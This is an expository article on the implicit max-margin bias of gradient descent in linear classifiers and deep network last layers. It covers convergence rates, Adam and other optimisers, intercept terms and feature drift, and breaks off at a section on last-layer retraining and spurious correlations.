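# Max-margin implicit bias in deep networks: training only the last layer, freezing the activations, and training every layer

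## Gradient descent on linearly separable data

A neural network usually has far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Plenty of these settings would do badly on new data, but gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to reach ones that do well, even when no term in the training objective favours them. The *implicit bias* of an algorithm is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

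Linear classification is the best-understood case. If a flat boundary can separate two classes of points, gradient descent on the usual loss function turns a linear classifier towards the boundary that keeps the largest distance from the nearest training points. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* and derived the rate of convergence, which is very slow. A deep network ends in a linear classifier, and under some conditions each of its other layers behaves like one too. How much of the theorem applies to deep networks depends on which layers are trained and on what happens inside the network during training.

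### Layers, features and gates

A fully connected network passes an input vector x through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, then applies the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), to every entry. The last layer takes one more weighted sum, with no ReLU after it, and produces a single number u. For a network with three layers of weights:

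u = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x))

The sign of u is the predicted class. The last hidden layer outputs a vector of *features* for the input x. The last layer maps these features linearly to u, so training it with the features fixed means training a linear classifier.

A ReLU unit either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. This on/off state is the unit's *gate*, and the list of all gates for one input is that input's *gate pattern*. When the gates are fixed, a ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by ones and zeros, and the network computes u = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with the gates on the diagonal. Then u is linear in any one of the weight matrices when the other two are also fixed.

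### The loss, the margin and the support vector machine

Take N training points xₙ with labels yₙ equal to +1 or −1, and a linear classifier with weight vector w. The points may be raw inputs, or features from a network whose earlier layers no longer change. The *logistic loss* on one point is log(1 + exp(−u)), where u = yₙ w·xₙ is the label times the output. It is 0.69 at u = 0, about 0.007 at u = 5, and about 5 at u = −5. For large positive u it is almost exactly exp(−u), which makes it an *exponential-tailed* loss. Training minimises the sum L(w) of the losses by repeating the step

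w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

with a step size η. With infinitesimally small steps the procedure becomes *gradient flow*, which is easier to analyse.

Replacing each xₙ by yₙxₙ simplifies the notation by making every label +1, and it leaves the loss unchanged. The data are then *linearly separable* if some w satisfies w·xₙ > 0 for all n. If the xₙ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as points, the data are separable whatever the labels are, because some w gives each point exactly the output its label calls for. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that a model with enough parameters can separate its training data even when the labels contain noise.

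Separable data usually have infinitely many separators. The *margin* of a separator is the smallest value of w·xₙ/‖w‖ over the training points, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Multiplying w by a positive constant leaves the margin alone, so one can always rescale w until its smallest output is exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin belongs to the shortest such vector:

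minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n.

This is the *hard-margin support vector machine* (SVM), and its solution ŵ is the *max-margin separator*. The solution is unique because if two different unit vectors both reached the largest margin, their average would have outputs at least as large as that margin and a norm below 1, so scaling it to unit norm would give a larger margin. The points with ŵ·xₙ = 1 lie exactly at the margin and are called *support vectors*.

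A simple test case has two points in the plane, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both with label +1, and a classifier without a bias term. A vector w = (a, b) separates them if a + b/4 and −a + b/4 are both positive, so the separating directions are those within about 14 degrees of the positive vertical axis. The SVM constraints require both sums to be at least 1. Adding them gives b/2 ≥ 2, so b ≥ 4, and the shortest vector that satisfies both constraints is ŵ = (0, 4). Both points are support vectors, and the margin is 1/4. The vector w = (1, 8) also classifies both points correctly, but its margin is only about 0.12.

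### The theorem

Soudry and colleagues' main result, Theorem 3 of their paper, needs separable data and a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail. It also needs a small enough fixed step size: below 2/(βσ²), where β is the smoothness constant of the loss (1/4 for the logistic loss) and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. Then, from any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

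where the residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Since log t outgrows both, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The weights themselves run off to infinity, which is harmless for classification because only the direction of w decides the predicted class.

Neither the margin nor the norm appears in the objective. The limit also doesn't depend on the starting point, whereas in underdetermined linear regression with the squared loss, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to where it began.

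"Almost all" excludes only datasets in which some point lies exactly at the margin but contributes nothing to ŵ. For example, if the points are (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4), both labelled +1, then ŵ = (2, 0) gives each of them output 1, but ŵ is four times the first point, so the second contributes nothing. Data drawn from a continuous distribution form such a dataset with probability zero, and the direction converges even for these datasets. Wu and colleagues note that later techniques remove the condition on the step size for logistic regression, extending the result to any fixed step size.

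Whether gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction depends on the tail of the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that it does for a wide family of losses whose tails decay faster than any polynomial, provided the iterates and gradients converge in direction, and that this result fails for polynomial tails. The hinge loss is exactly zero beyond a threshold, so gradient descent typically stops at a finite point that depends on the initialization.

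### How the argument works

When the data are linearly separable, the loss has no finite minimiser. For any separator w*, the inner product of w* with the gradient ∇L(w) is a sum of terms ℓ′(w·xₙ) w*·xₙ, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. The slope is negative and w*·xₙ is positive, so the sum is negative and the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient to zero, which requires every output w·xₙ, and therefore the norm of w, to grow without bound.

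Now look at which points supply the gradient. With the pure exponential loss, each step moves w along

−∇L(w) = Σₙ exp(−w·xₙ) xₙ

so a point counts in proportion to exp(−output). Suppose one point has output 10 and another has output 20. The nearer point weighs about 22,000 times as much. Double w without turning it, and the ratio becomes about 500 million. As the norm grows, points far from the boundary drop out of the sum, and the updates become combinations of the nearest points alone, with non-negative coefficients. Whatever w was at the start is a fixed vector that the accumulated updates eventually swamp. If w(t) has a limiting direction, that direction is therefore a non-negative combination of support vectors. After rescaling so that the smallest output is 1:

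ŵ = Σₙ αₙ xₙ, with αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 whenever ŵ·xₙ > 1.

Together with the constraints ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1, these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the SVM problem, the first-order conditions that a constrained optimum has to satisfy. Roughly, they mean that only the constraints that hold with equality keep ŵ from being shorter.

In general a KKT point need not be an optimum. Here it is, because the SVM problem is convex, and a short calculation proves it. Let w be any vector that meets the constraints. Then

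w·ŵ = Σₙ αₙ w·xₙ ≥ Σₙ αₙ = Σₙ αₙ ŵ·xₙ = ‖ŵ‖²

and since w·ŵ is at most ‖w‖‖ŵ‖, the vector w is at least as long as ŵ. The first inequality uses the fact that each output w·xₙ is linear in w. The outputs of a deep network are not linear in all the weights together, and there, as Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, point out, the KKT conditions do not guarantee even a local optimum.

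The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If the support vectors have output g, the gradient has size about exp(−g), so g grows at the rate dg/dt = exp(−g), which gives g = log t up to a constant.

So far the argument assumes that a limiting direction exists. Soudry and colleagues remove the assumption by guessing the answer and bounding the error. For gradient flow with the exponential loss and non-degenerate data, their proof fits in a few lines. Choose a constant vector w̃ with exp(−xₙ·w̃) = αₙ for every support vector, and define the error r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃. The rate of change of ½‖r‖² splits into two parts:

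- Support vectors contribute (1/t) Σₙ αₙ (exp(−zₙ) − 1) zₙ, where zₙ = xₙ·r. Each term is zero or negative, because exp(−z) − 1 and z always have opposite signs.
- All other points contribute at most a constant times t^(−θ), where θ is the smallest value of ŵ·xₙ among them. Since θ > 1, the total over all time is finite.

So ‖r‖ stays bounded. The general proof, which covers finite steps and losses that are only approximately exponential, follows the same argument with more error terms.

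The two-point example has an exact solution. Its KKT weights are α₁ = α₂ = 8, since 8x₁ + 8x₂ = (0, 4). Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, starting from the origin, symmetry keeps the first coordinate at zero, and the second equals 4 log(1 + t/8). The weight vector is therefore ŵ log t plus a residual that converges to (0, −4 log 8), as the theorem requires. Starting at (2, 0), which misclassifies x₂, makes little difference. The path (a, b) then satisfies sinh(a) = sinh(2) exp(−4b), so by the time b reaches 1, a has dropped from 2 to about 0.07 and both points are on the correct side.

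### Rates

Soudry and colleagues derive the following rates from the formula for w(t). These rates hold for almost all datasets. For the exceptions, the rates for the direction and the angle have an extra log log t factor.

| Quantity | After t steps |
|---|---|
| Training loss | O(1/t) |
| Norm of w(t) | grows like log t |
| Distance from w(t)/‖w(t)‖ to ŵ/‖ŵ‖ | O(1/log t) |
| One minus the cosine of the angle to ŵ | O(1/log² t) |
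| Gap between the current and the largest margin | O(1/log t) |

A single data point shows how slowly the direction of w can converge. With x = (1, 0) and gradient flow on the exponential loss from w = (0, 1), the first coordinate of w grows as log(1 + t), while the second stays at 1 because its gradient is zero. At t = 1,000,000 the loss is about one millionth, but w still points about 4 degrees away from ŵ. Halving that angle requires roughly squaring the training time, so w doesn't get within 2 degrees until about t = 3 trillion.

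The two-point example converges much faster than 1/log t, so it is somewhat misleading. The 1/log t term is the component of the residual perpendicular to ŵ, divided by the growing norm. The residual depends on the KKT weights. When these weights are equal, as in the two-point example, the residual lies along ŵ and the slow term vanishes. When the support vectors have unequal weights, the residual has a component perpendicular to ŵ, and both the direction and the margin converge at the 1/log t rate.

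The slow convergence matters less when an approximate max-margin separator is enough. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that the weights roughly align with ŵ much earlier than the asymptotic rates suggest. For inputs of norm at most 1 and a margin of γ, the proof guarantees a cosine between the weights and ŵ of only about γ, or √γ on favourable data. With a margin of 0.1, the guaranteed angle is about 72 degrees even on favourable data. Bao's simulations show better alignment, and closing the gap between the guarantee and the simulations is still an open problem. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites a more reassuring result by Ohad Shamir, which shows that well before convergence the classifier has a large enough margin on enough of the data to generalise well.

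The logarithmic convergence rate is specific to plain gradient descent with fixed steps. Nacson and colleagues reduced the margin gap to log t/√t by enlarging the step as the gradient shrinks, and *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists a rate of 1/t for normalised gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam can also change which separator training converges to.

### What this means for training and stopping

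The loss falls like 1/t but the margin error only like 1/log t, so the boundary may still be turning when the training loss is already close to zero. Standard generalisation bounds give better guarantees on new data when the margin is larger. Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason why it can help to keep training after the training error has reached zero.

It also explains a pattern that looks like overfitting. Suppose ŵ misclassifies at least one point in a validation set, a held-out sample used to monitor training. As w(t) grows along ŵ, its output on that point becomes more negative and the logistic loss there increases, both roughly in proportion to log t. The validation loss therefore rises without limit. The validation error, the share of points misclassified, depends only on the direction of w and may be falling at the same time. Soudry and colleagues recommend using the error,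 not the loss, to decide when to stop training, and they measured the same pattern in a convolutional image classifier.

Rising loss can be harmful, however. Wu and colleagues studied data in which the labels are partly random, so even the best classifier makes mistakes, but the model has enough dimensions to separate the training set. If gradient descent runs to convergence on such data, its expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. Stopping at the right time avoids both problems.

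Longer training can also increase classification error. For a broad class of these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, error on new data rose once training had begun to fit every label. The ideal stopping time in the theorems depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, and other researchers have found noisy settings where the max-margin separator does fine. But the case for training longer is much stronger with clean labels than with noisy ones.

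### Bias terms and more than two classes

These results are for classifiers of the form w·x, without an intercept. The usual way to add an intercept b is to append a constant 1 to every input, and the theorem then applies to the longer vectors. But the resulting separator minimises ‖w‖² + b², while the standard SVM minimises only ‖w‖², so the two can give different boundaries.

With K classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which generalises the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost all separable datasets and small enough steps, each vector again grows as ŵₖ log t plus a bounded residual. Together, the ŵₖ solve the K-class SVM, which minimises the sum of the ‖wₖ‖² under the constraint that every point's correct class outscores every other class by at least 1.

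## Training only the last layer on fixed features

Take a network with three layers of weights and hold W₁ and W₂ still, so that only the last layer trains. Each training input xₙ then produces the same feature vector hₙ = σ(W₂ σ(W₁ xₙ)) at every step, and the network's output is v·hₙ, where v is the weight vector of the last layer. The loss becomes

L(v) = Σₙ log(1 + exp(−yₙ v·hₙ))

which is logistic regression with hₙ in the place of xₙ. It is convex in v, however non-linear the network is in its input. Nothing in Soudry and colleagues' theorem depends on where the points come from, so if the features are separable, it applies word for word, with v̂, the max-margin separator of the features, in the place of ŵ.

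For the logistic loss, their upper bound on the step size is now 8/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the features hₙ, so a frozen network with large features needs small steps to stay below it. Larger constant steps converge to the same limit, but according to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) they can make the loss rise and fall.

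### Which margin grows

Gradient descent on v maximises the smallest value of yₙ v·hₙ/‖v‖, which is a distance in feature space. This distance is only loosely linked to the distance from xₙ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so moving an input by a distance d moves its features by at most Kd, where K is the product of the largest singular values of the frozen matrices. An input therefore has to move by at least margin/K, and possibly much further, before its class can change.

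The two-point example shows how much depends on the frozen layer. The points are again x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and the network has one frozen hidden layer with two ReLU units and no bias terms. Here are three choices of hidden weights, with names for later use:

| Hidden layer | Weights of the two units | Features of x₁ | Features of x₂ | v̂ | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
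| Horizontal | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Vertical | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (1/4, 0) | (1/4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.25 |
| Lopsided | (1, 0) and (−1/2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |

With the horizontal layer, the SVM constraints are v₁ ≥ 1 and v₂ ≥ 1, so v̂ = (1, 1) and the margin is 1/√2. The vertical layer passes on only the second coordinate, which is 1/4 for both points. Both constraints become v₁/4 ≥ 1, so training the last layer cannot raise the margin above 1/4. This is also the largest margin of a linear classifier on the raw inputs, so the vertical layer does not improve the margin.

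Gradient flow on the exponential loss has an exact solution in both cases if v starts at the origin. On the horizontal layer, v(t) = (1, 1) log(1 + t). On the vertical layer, v₁(t) = 4 log(1 + t/8), the same path the linear classifier took, and v₂ stays at zero because its unit is off for both points.

The margins 0.71 and 0.25 are comparable because the two hidden layers have the same weight norm. Multiplying all hidden weights by 10 would multiply the features and the margin by 10 without changing which inputs the network can classify. Relative to the length of the features, the vertical layer has the larger margin (1 against 0.71) because it maps both points to the same features. The horizontal network's output is proportional to |a| for an input (a, b), so it is zero only on the vertical axis. Each point is at distance 1 from that axis in input space, while the bound margin/K guarantees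 only 0.5.

### Separable features

How likely is it that some last layer can fit the labels? Thomas Cover answered a version of this question in 1965. Take N feature vectors in d dimensions in *general position*, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᴺ ways to label them with +1 and −1. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

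C(N, d) = 2 Σᵢ (N−1 choose i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by induction. He adds a point to N existing ones and considers any labelling of the old points that some hyperplane separates. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, tilting that hyperplane slightly one way or the other puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two separable ones. Otherwise it yields one. C(N, d−1) of the old labellings yield two, because forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

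If N is at most d, the sum includes all the binomial coefficients and equals 2ᴺ⁻¹, so every labelling is separable. At N = 2d, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so half of the labellings are separable. When d is large, the fraction of separable labellings drops abruptly around N = 2d. With 1,000 features, it falls from all but about one in a million at 1,800 points to about one in 100,000 at 2,200 points.

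Cover's count gives every labelling equal weight. Real labels are related to the inputs, and good features reflect that relation, so a last layer can often separate far more than 2d points. The count can also overestimate what a last layer can separate, because frozen ReLU features need not be in general position. For example, the vertical layer maps x₁ and x₂ to the same vector. If the two points had opposite labels, a linear classifier on the raw inputs could separate them with w = (1, 0), but no last layer on top of the vertical layer could.

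Something similar happens with hidden weights (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both units are off for x₁, whose features are (0, 0), while x₂ has features (1, 0). The output on x₁ is zero whatever v is, so its logistic loss stays at log 2, while v₁ grows without limit and drives the loss on x₂ to zero.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, analysed gradient descent in all such cases. They assign a point to the separable part of the data if some vector classifies it correctly and puts no other point on the wrong side. The remaining points span a subspace S. Within S the loss has a unique finite minimiser, and the component of v in S converges to it. In the directions orthogonal to S, the weights grow like log t towards the max-margin separator of the separable part. Gradient descent therefore follows a ray in a max-margin direction, which generally starts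 at a finite offset from the origin. In their analysis, with steps that shrink like 1/√t, the squared error is about (log t)²/√t for the offset and log log t/log t for the direction, so the offset converges much faster.

This mixture cannot occur when the features are in general position. If a vector u classifies some points strictly correctly and leaves the rest on the boundary, then at most d − 1 points lie on the boundary, and they are linearly independent. A small change to u therefore moves them all to the correct side while keeping the other points correct, so the data are fully separable. Generic features are thus either fully separable or not separable at all. If they are separable, the last layer converges in direction to the max-margin solution. If not, it converges to a finite logistic-regression fit that does not depend on the margin. Mixtures come from structure in the data,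 such as dead units or repeated inputs.

### One context with several continuations

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text, called the *context*. The same short context can appear many times in the training text with different continuations. The last layer, or *decoder*, multiplies the context's feature vector by a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Identical contexts have identical features, so any decoder gives them the same probabilities. When their continuations differ, the loss cannot reach zero. Its lower bound is the entropy of the continuations in the training text, given their contexts.

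Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed gradient descent on the decoder alone, with the context features fixed. Suppose that in the training text a certain context is followed by "doctor" three times out of four, by "lawyer" once in four, and never by "run". To approach the lower bound, the decoder needs a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.1 between the scores of "doctor" and "lawyer", and an infinite gap between either of them and "run". The two demands concern different parts of W. On the subspace that controls gaps between tokens that do follow a context, W converges to the finite solution that matches the observed log-odds. On the orthogonal complement W grows without bound, and its direction converges to the solution of a modified SVM:

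minimise ‖W‖ subject to: all tokens seen after a context score equally there, and each of them outscores every unseen token by at least 1.

Because the finite part of W stays bounded, this SVM alone determines W's limiting direction. The SVM depends only on which tokens follow which contexts, not on how often, so a continuation that appeared once in the training text enters the constraints in the same way as one that appeared thousands of times. When every context has a single continuation, the finite part disappears and the result reduces to the K-class SVM.

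Thrampoulidis's theorem requires that both demands be feasible. They are feasible if the features have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts and the feature matrix has full rank. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of his experiments, with three contexts in two dimensions and a vocabulary of five words, gradient descent behaved as the theorem predicts. But real training text has far more distinct contexts than a decoder has feature dimensions, and Thrampoulidis notes that relaxing the requirement would mean moving from linear to non-convex models. For the decoder of a full-scale language model, the theorem shows what kind of limit to expect if the features were rich enough, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

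### A loss with an exponential tail

The logistic and cross-entropy losses meet this condition. The hinge loss and losses with polynomial tails behave as they do in the linear case.

Among losses that lead to the max-margin separator, the tail of the loss affects how fast training converges to it. Nacson and colleagues showed that with a fixed step size, no tail heavier than exponential makes the margin error shrink faster than 1/log t. For a loss whose slope decays like exp(−u²), which is lighter than exponential, their bound on the error is 1/√(log t). So the usual losses are about as good as a fixed step size allows.

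The tail also determines which changes to the loss matter in the long run. People who train on imbalanced data often multiply the loss on rare examples by a constant. For the exponential loss, c exp(−u) = exp(−(u − log c)), so the constant only shifts the output by log c, which becomes negligible as the outputs grow. If we multiply the loss on x₁ by 100 on the horizontal layer, gradient flow gives v = (log(1 + 100t), log(1 + t)). The limiting direction is still (1, 1), but v is about 8 degrees away from it at t = 1,000,000 and gets within one degree only when t is around 10⁵⁶, so the effect of reweighting would outlast any real training run.

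Changing the rate of decay does move the limit. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, studied a loss that divides the score gaps of class y by a constant δ_y. Each point of that class must then have a gap of at least δ_y instead of 1. With δ = 2 for x₁ and δ = 1 for x₂ on the horizontal layer, v̂ is (2, 1). Mor and Carmon wanted this effect because they found that the ordinary max-margin classifier can do badly on rare classes. In their model, noise from the common classes' examples dominates the weight vectors of the rare ones.

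### No fixed weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖v‖² to the loss. The penalised loss has a finite minimiser, and gradient descent goes there instead of running off to infinity. For the exponential loss on points labelled +1, the minimiser satisfies

2λv = Σₙ exp(−v·hₙ) hₙ

so v is a combination of all the feature vectors, and points far from the boundary still have some weight. It is generally not the max-margin separator for any fixed λ above zero, as Soudry and colleagues point out. They also cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues, which shows that the direction of the minimiser does approach the max-margin separator as λ shrinks to zero.

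The minimiser's direction approaches that of v̂ slowly as λ shrinks. On the lopsided layer, where v̂ = (1, 2), the minimiser for λ = 0.01 is about (2.9, 3.8), so the second weight is only 1.3 times the first. At λ = 0.000001 it is about (10.8, 19.0), a ratio of 1.8. The margins differ less, at 0.40 and 0.44 against a maximum of 0.45, so a small penalty reduces the margin only slightly in this example.

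Weight decay ends the benefit of long training. Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient descent without a penalty keeps the weights close to those that minimize the loss among all weights of the same norm. Training longer increases this norm, but weight decay stops the increase once the penalty balances the gradient of the loss.

### Plain gradient descent

The theorem defines the max-margin separator with the Euclidean norm ‖v‖, and gradient descent is steepest descent in that norm. If the steps are small enough, using random mini-batches or momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, doesn't change the limit. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) reviews the proofs.

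Adam, probably the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, behaves differently. For each weight it keeps running averages m of the gradient and s of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by η m/√(s + ε), where ε is a constant, usually around 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √s nearly cancels the size of the gradient, so every weight moves at a similar speed whether its gradient is large or small.

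With a single training point whose features are (2, 1), gradient descent and Adam move the last-layer weights v in different directions. Gradient descent moves v along (2, 1), the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. Adam's steps have roughly equal entries, so it moves v along (1, 1). This direction maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, which divides the output by the largest absolute entry of v instead of by its Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ margin is 3 for (1, 1) and 2.5 for (2, 1).

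Soudry and colleagues had already found in an experiment that, after 2 million epochs on a small dataset with one stretched coordinate, gradient descent had converged to the Euclidean max-margin separator but Adam had not. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) identifies Adam's limit for logistic regression on separable data. If ε is zero and the learning rate shrinks to zero but has an infinite sum, the ℓ∞ margin of Adam's weights converges to the largest possible one. If only one direction attains that margin, the weights converge to that direction.

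Adam also gets there faster. With a learning rate proportional to t^(−a), Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the ℓ∞ margin as follows:

| Decay exponent a | Margin error after t steps |
|---|---|
| below 2/3 | t^(−a/2) |
| 2/3 | t^(−1/3) log t |
| between 2/3 and 1 | t^(−(1−a)) |
| 1 | 1/log t |

These rates are polynomial except at a = 1, whereas gradient descent with fixed steps has a rate of only 1/log t. All of them require every weight to have a non-zero gradient at the start. A ReLU unit that is off for all training points violates this requirement, but its weight never changes, so one can leave the unit out of the feature vector.

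As the loss goes to zero, so does s, and the constant ε eventually becomes much larger than s. The division then no longer depends on the gradient, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. An earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, kept ε positive and so found that Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin in the limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom run Adam long enough to reach that stage. The limit that describes a real last layer therefore depends on how small its gradients are by the end of training.

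It also depends on the learning rate schedule. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analysed a continuous-time version of Adam without ε and with a learning rate proportional to t^α. Their results cover many kinds of network; for a linear classifier, and so for a last layer on fixed features, they come to this:

- For α below 0, a decaying rate, Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin.
- For α from 0 to 1/2, which includes a constant rate, they prove the same limit if the direction of the gradient converges to a vector with no zero entries. Whether it holds without that condition is an open question.
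- For α above 1/2, Adam maximises a Euclidean margin in which each weight has its own scale factor. The factors depend on the gradients met during training, so different starting points can lead to different separators.

The reason is that Adam's average s retains old squared gradients, roughly the last thousand with the common setting β₂ = 0.999. If the learning rate decays, the gradient hardly changes over a thousand steps, so √s is close to the gradient's current size and each step is close to the sign of the gradient. If the learning rate grows quickly enough, the gradient shrinks faster than the old values decay out of s. The early gradients then dominate s, the ratios between its entries freeze, and Adam behaves like gradient descent on permanently rescaled coordinates. Few people would train a last layer with a learning rate that grows faster than √t, but for deeper networks the thresholds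 on α are lower, and an ordinary constant rate can fall into this last regime, as the section on training every layer explains.

AdamW, the variant of Adam with built-in weight decay, has a different kind of limit. Xie and Li, cited by Gronich and Vardi, showed that its limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight.

Other optimisers besides Adam have their own margins. Li and colleagues studied *steepest descent*, a family of methods that take a step of fixed length, measured in a chosen norm, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, and the spectral norm of the weight matrix gives Muon, a recent optimiser for language models. When every step uses the full training set, each method maximises the margin defined by its norm. For a last layer with a single output, the weight matrix has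 one row, so its spectral norm equals its Euclidean length and the Muon margin is the ordinary one. With three or more classes, the two margins generally differ.

Small batches disturb these methods more than they do plain gradient descent, because rescaling a noisy gradient to a fixed length magnifies the noise. Li and colleagues proved convergence without momentum only for full batches, and they built a dataset on which mini-batch training fails. With momentum, training converges to approximately the maximum margin, and the gap shrinks to zero as the batches grow or the momentum averages over more steps. Variance reduction, which regularly recomputes the full gradient, reaches the exact limit for every batch size but converges more slowly.

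### The bias term

Most last layers have an intercept b, so the output is v·h + b. As in the linear case, the limit then minimises ‖v‖² + b², whereas the textbook SVM minimises only ‖v‖².

The learning rate of the intercept changes the problem again. Suppose that v trains with step size η and b with step size η′. Write b = cb̃ with c² = η′/η. A step of size η′ on b is then the same as a step of size η on b̃, so gradient descent with a common step size is running on (v, b̃), and its limit minimises

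‖v‖² + b̃² = ‖v‖² + (η/η′) b².

Mor and Carmon state this result for several classes with a penalty ρ‖b‖² on the intercept. They define ρ as (η/η′)², but the substitution gives ρ = η/η′. A large η′ makes the penalty small and brings the limit close to the textbook SVM, while a tiny η′ makes the penalty large and brings the limit close to that of a classifier without an intercept.

The two-point example has no bias term because both labels are +1, so the textbook SVM with an intercept would set v = 0 and b = 1 and ignore the features. With a penalty ρb² on the intercept, the solution on the horizontal layer is v₁ = v₂ = ρ/(2 + ρ) and b = 2/(2 + ρ). Equal step sizes give ρ = 1, so v̂ = (1/3, 1/3) and b = 2/3, and the intercept accounts for two thirds of each point's output.

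### Features that settle late

Soudry and colleagues observe that the theorem still applies if the earlier layers are trained at first, as long as the features become fixed and separable after a finite number of steps. Training before that point only sets the initial value of v, and the limit doesn't depend on that value.

Soudry and colleagues name two situations in which the features can become fixed, at least approximately. If the last hidden layer is *quantised*, so that each feature can take only a few allowed values, small changes to the earlier weights don't change the features unless a unit crosses a threshold between two values. Once the crossings stop, the theorem holds exactly. The features can also become approximately fixed if a step such as batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input across a batch of examples, comes before the last hidden layer. Soudry and colleagues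 don't prove that training reaches either state, and they don't say how close to fixed is close enough.

The following estimate is a heuristic, not a theorem. Suppose that the features at time t are hₙ + δₙ(t), where hₙ is the final value and δₙ(t) is the remaining drift. Under the exponential loss, a point with label +1 counts in the gradient in proportion to

exp(−v·hₙ) × exp(−v·δₙ(t)).

The norm of v grows like ‖v̂‖ log t, so the drift changes the exponent by at most about ‖v̂‖ ‖δₙ(t)‖ log t. On the horizontal layer, ‖v‖ is about 19.5 at t = 1,000,000, so a drift of 0.01 along v changes a point's share of the gradient by about 20 percent, and a drift of 0.05 changes it by a factor of about 2.7.

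If the feature drift shrinks at least as fast as 1/log t, it changes the loss on each point by a bounded factor. Like multiplying the loss on some points by a constant, this changes the residual but not the limiting direction of v. If the drift dies out more slowly, the shift in the outputs grows but stays small relative to log t. The direction of v should then still converge to the max-margin separator of the final features, with an error of about the size of the drift. A drift that never dies out is an obstacle because the max-margin separator keeps moving. By the millionth step, v turns so slowly that it would trail far behind any feature that is still changing noticeably.

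The exception is multiplying all the features by the same positive number s. The max-margin separator then becomes v̂/s, which points the same way, so the features can keep growing together without changing the target, provided they don't grow too fast. The outputs are s times as large, so the gradient vanishes sooner and the norm of v grows only like (log t)/s. If s grows more slowly than log t, the norm still goes to infinity and the starting weights still become irrelevant. If s grows as fast as log t or faster, v moves only a finite distance in total.

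For instance, if the data is a single point at (1, 0), its features grow in proportion to t, and v starts at (0, 1), then the first weight levels off at a finite value while the second stays at 1, so v never points along (1, 0). Normalisation prevents this by keeping the features from growing with the earlier weights. Whether features settle in practice has to be measured, and the section on image classifiers discusses this under the name neural collapse.

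## Last-layer retraining and linear probes on pretrained networks

Last-layer retraining and linear probing both train a linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained network. Retraining replaces the network's last layer to correct its mistakes, while probing leaves the network unchanged and uses the classifier to find out what information the features contain. Since the features never change, the max-margin theorem applies in full if they are separable, the loss has an exponential tail and no penalty term, and gradient descent runs for long enough. In practice, at least one of these conditions often fails.

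### Spurious correlations and deep feature reweighting

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can therefore classify most of the images correctly by looking at the background. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of label and background.

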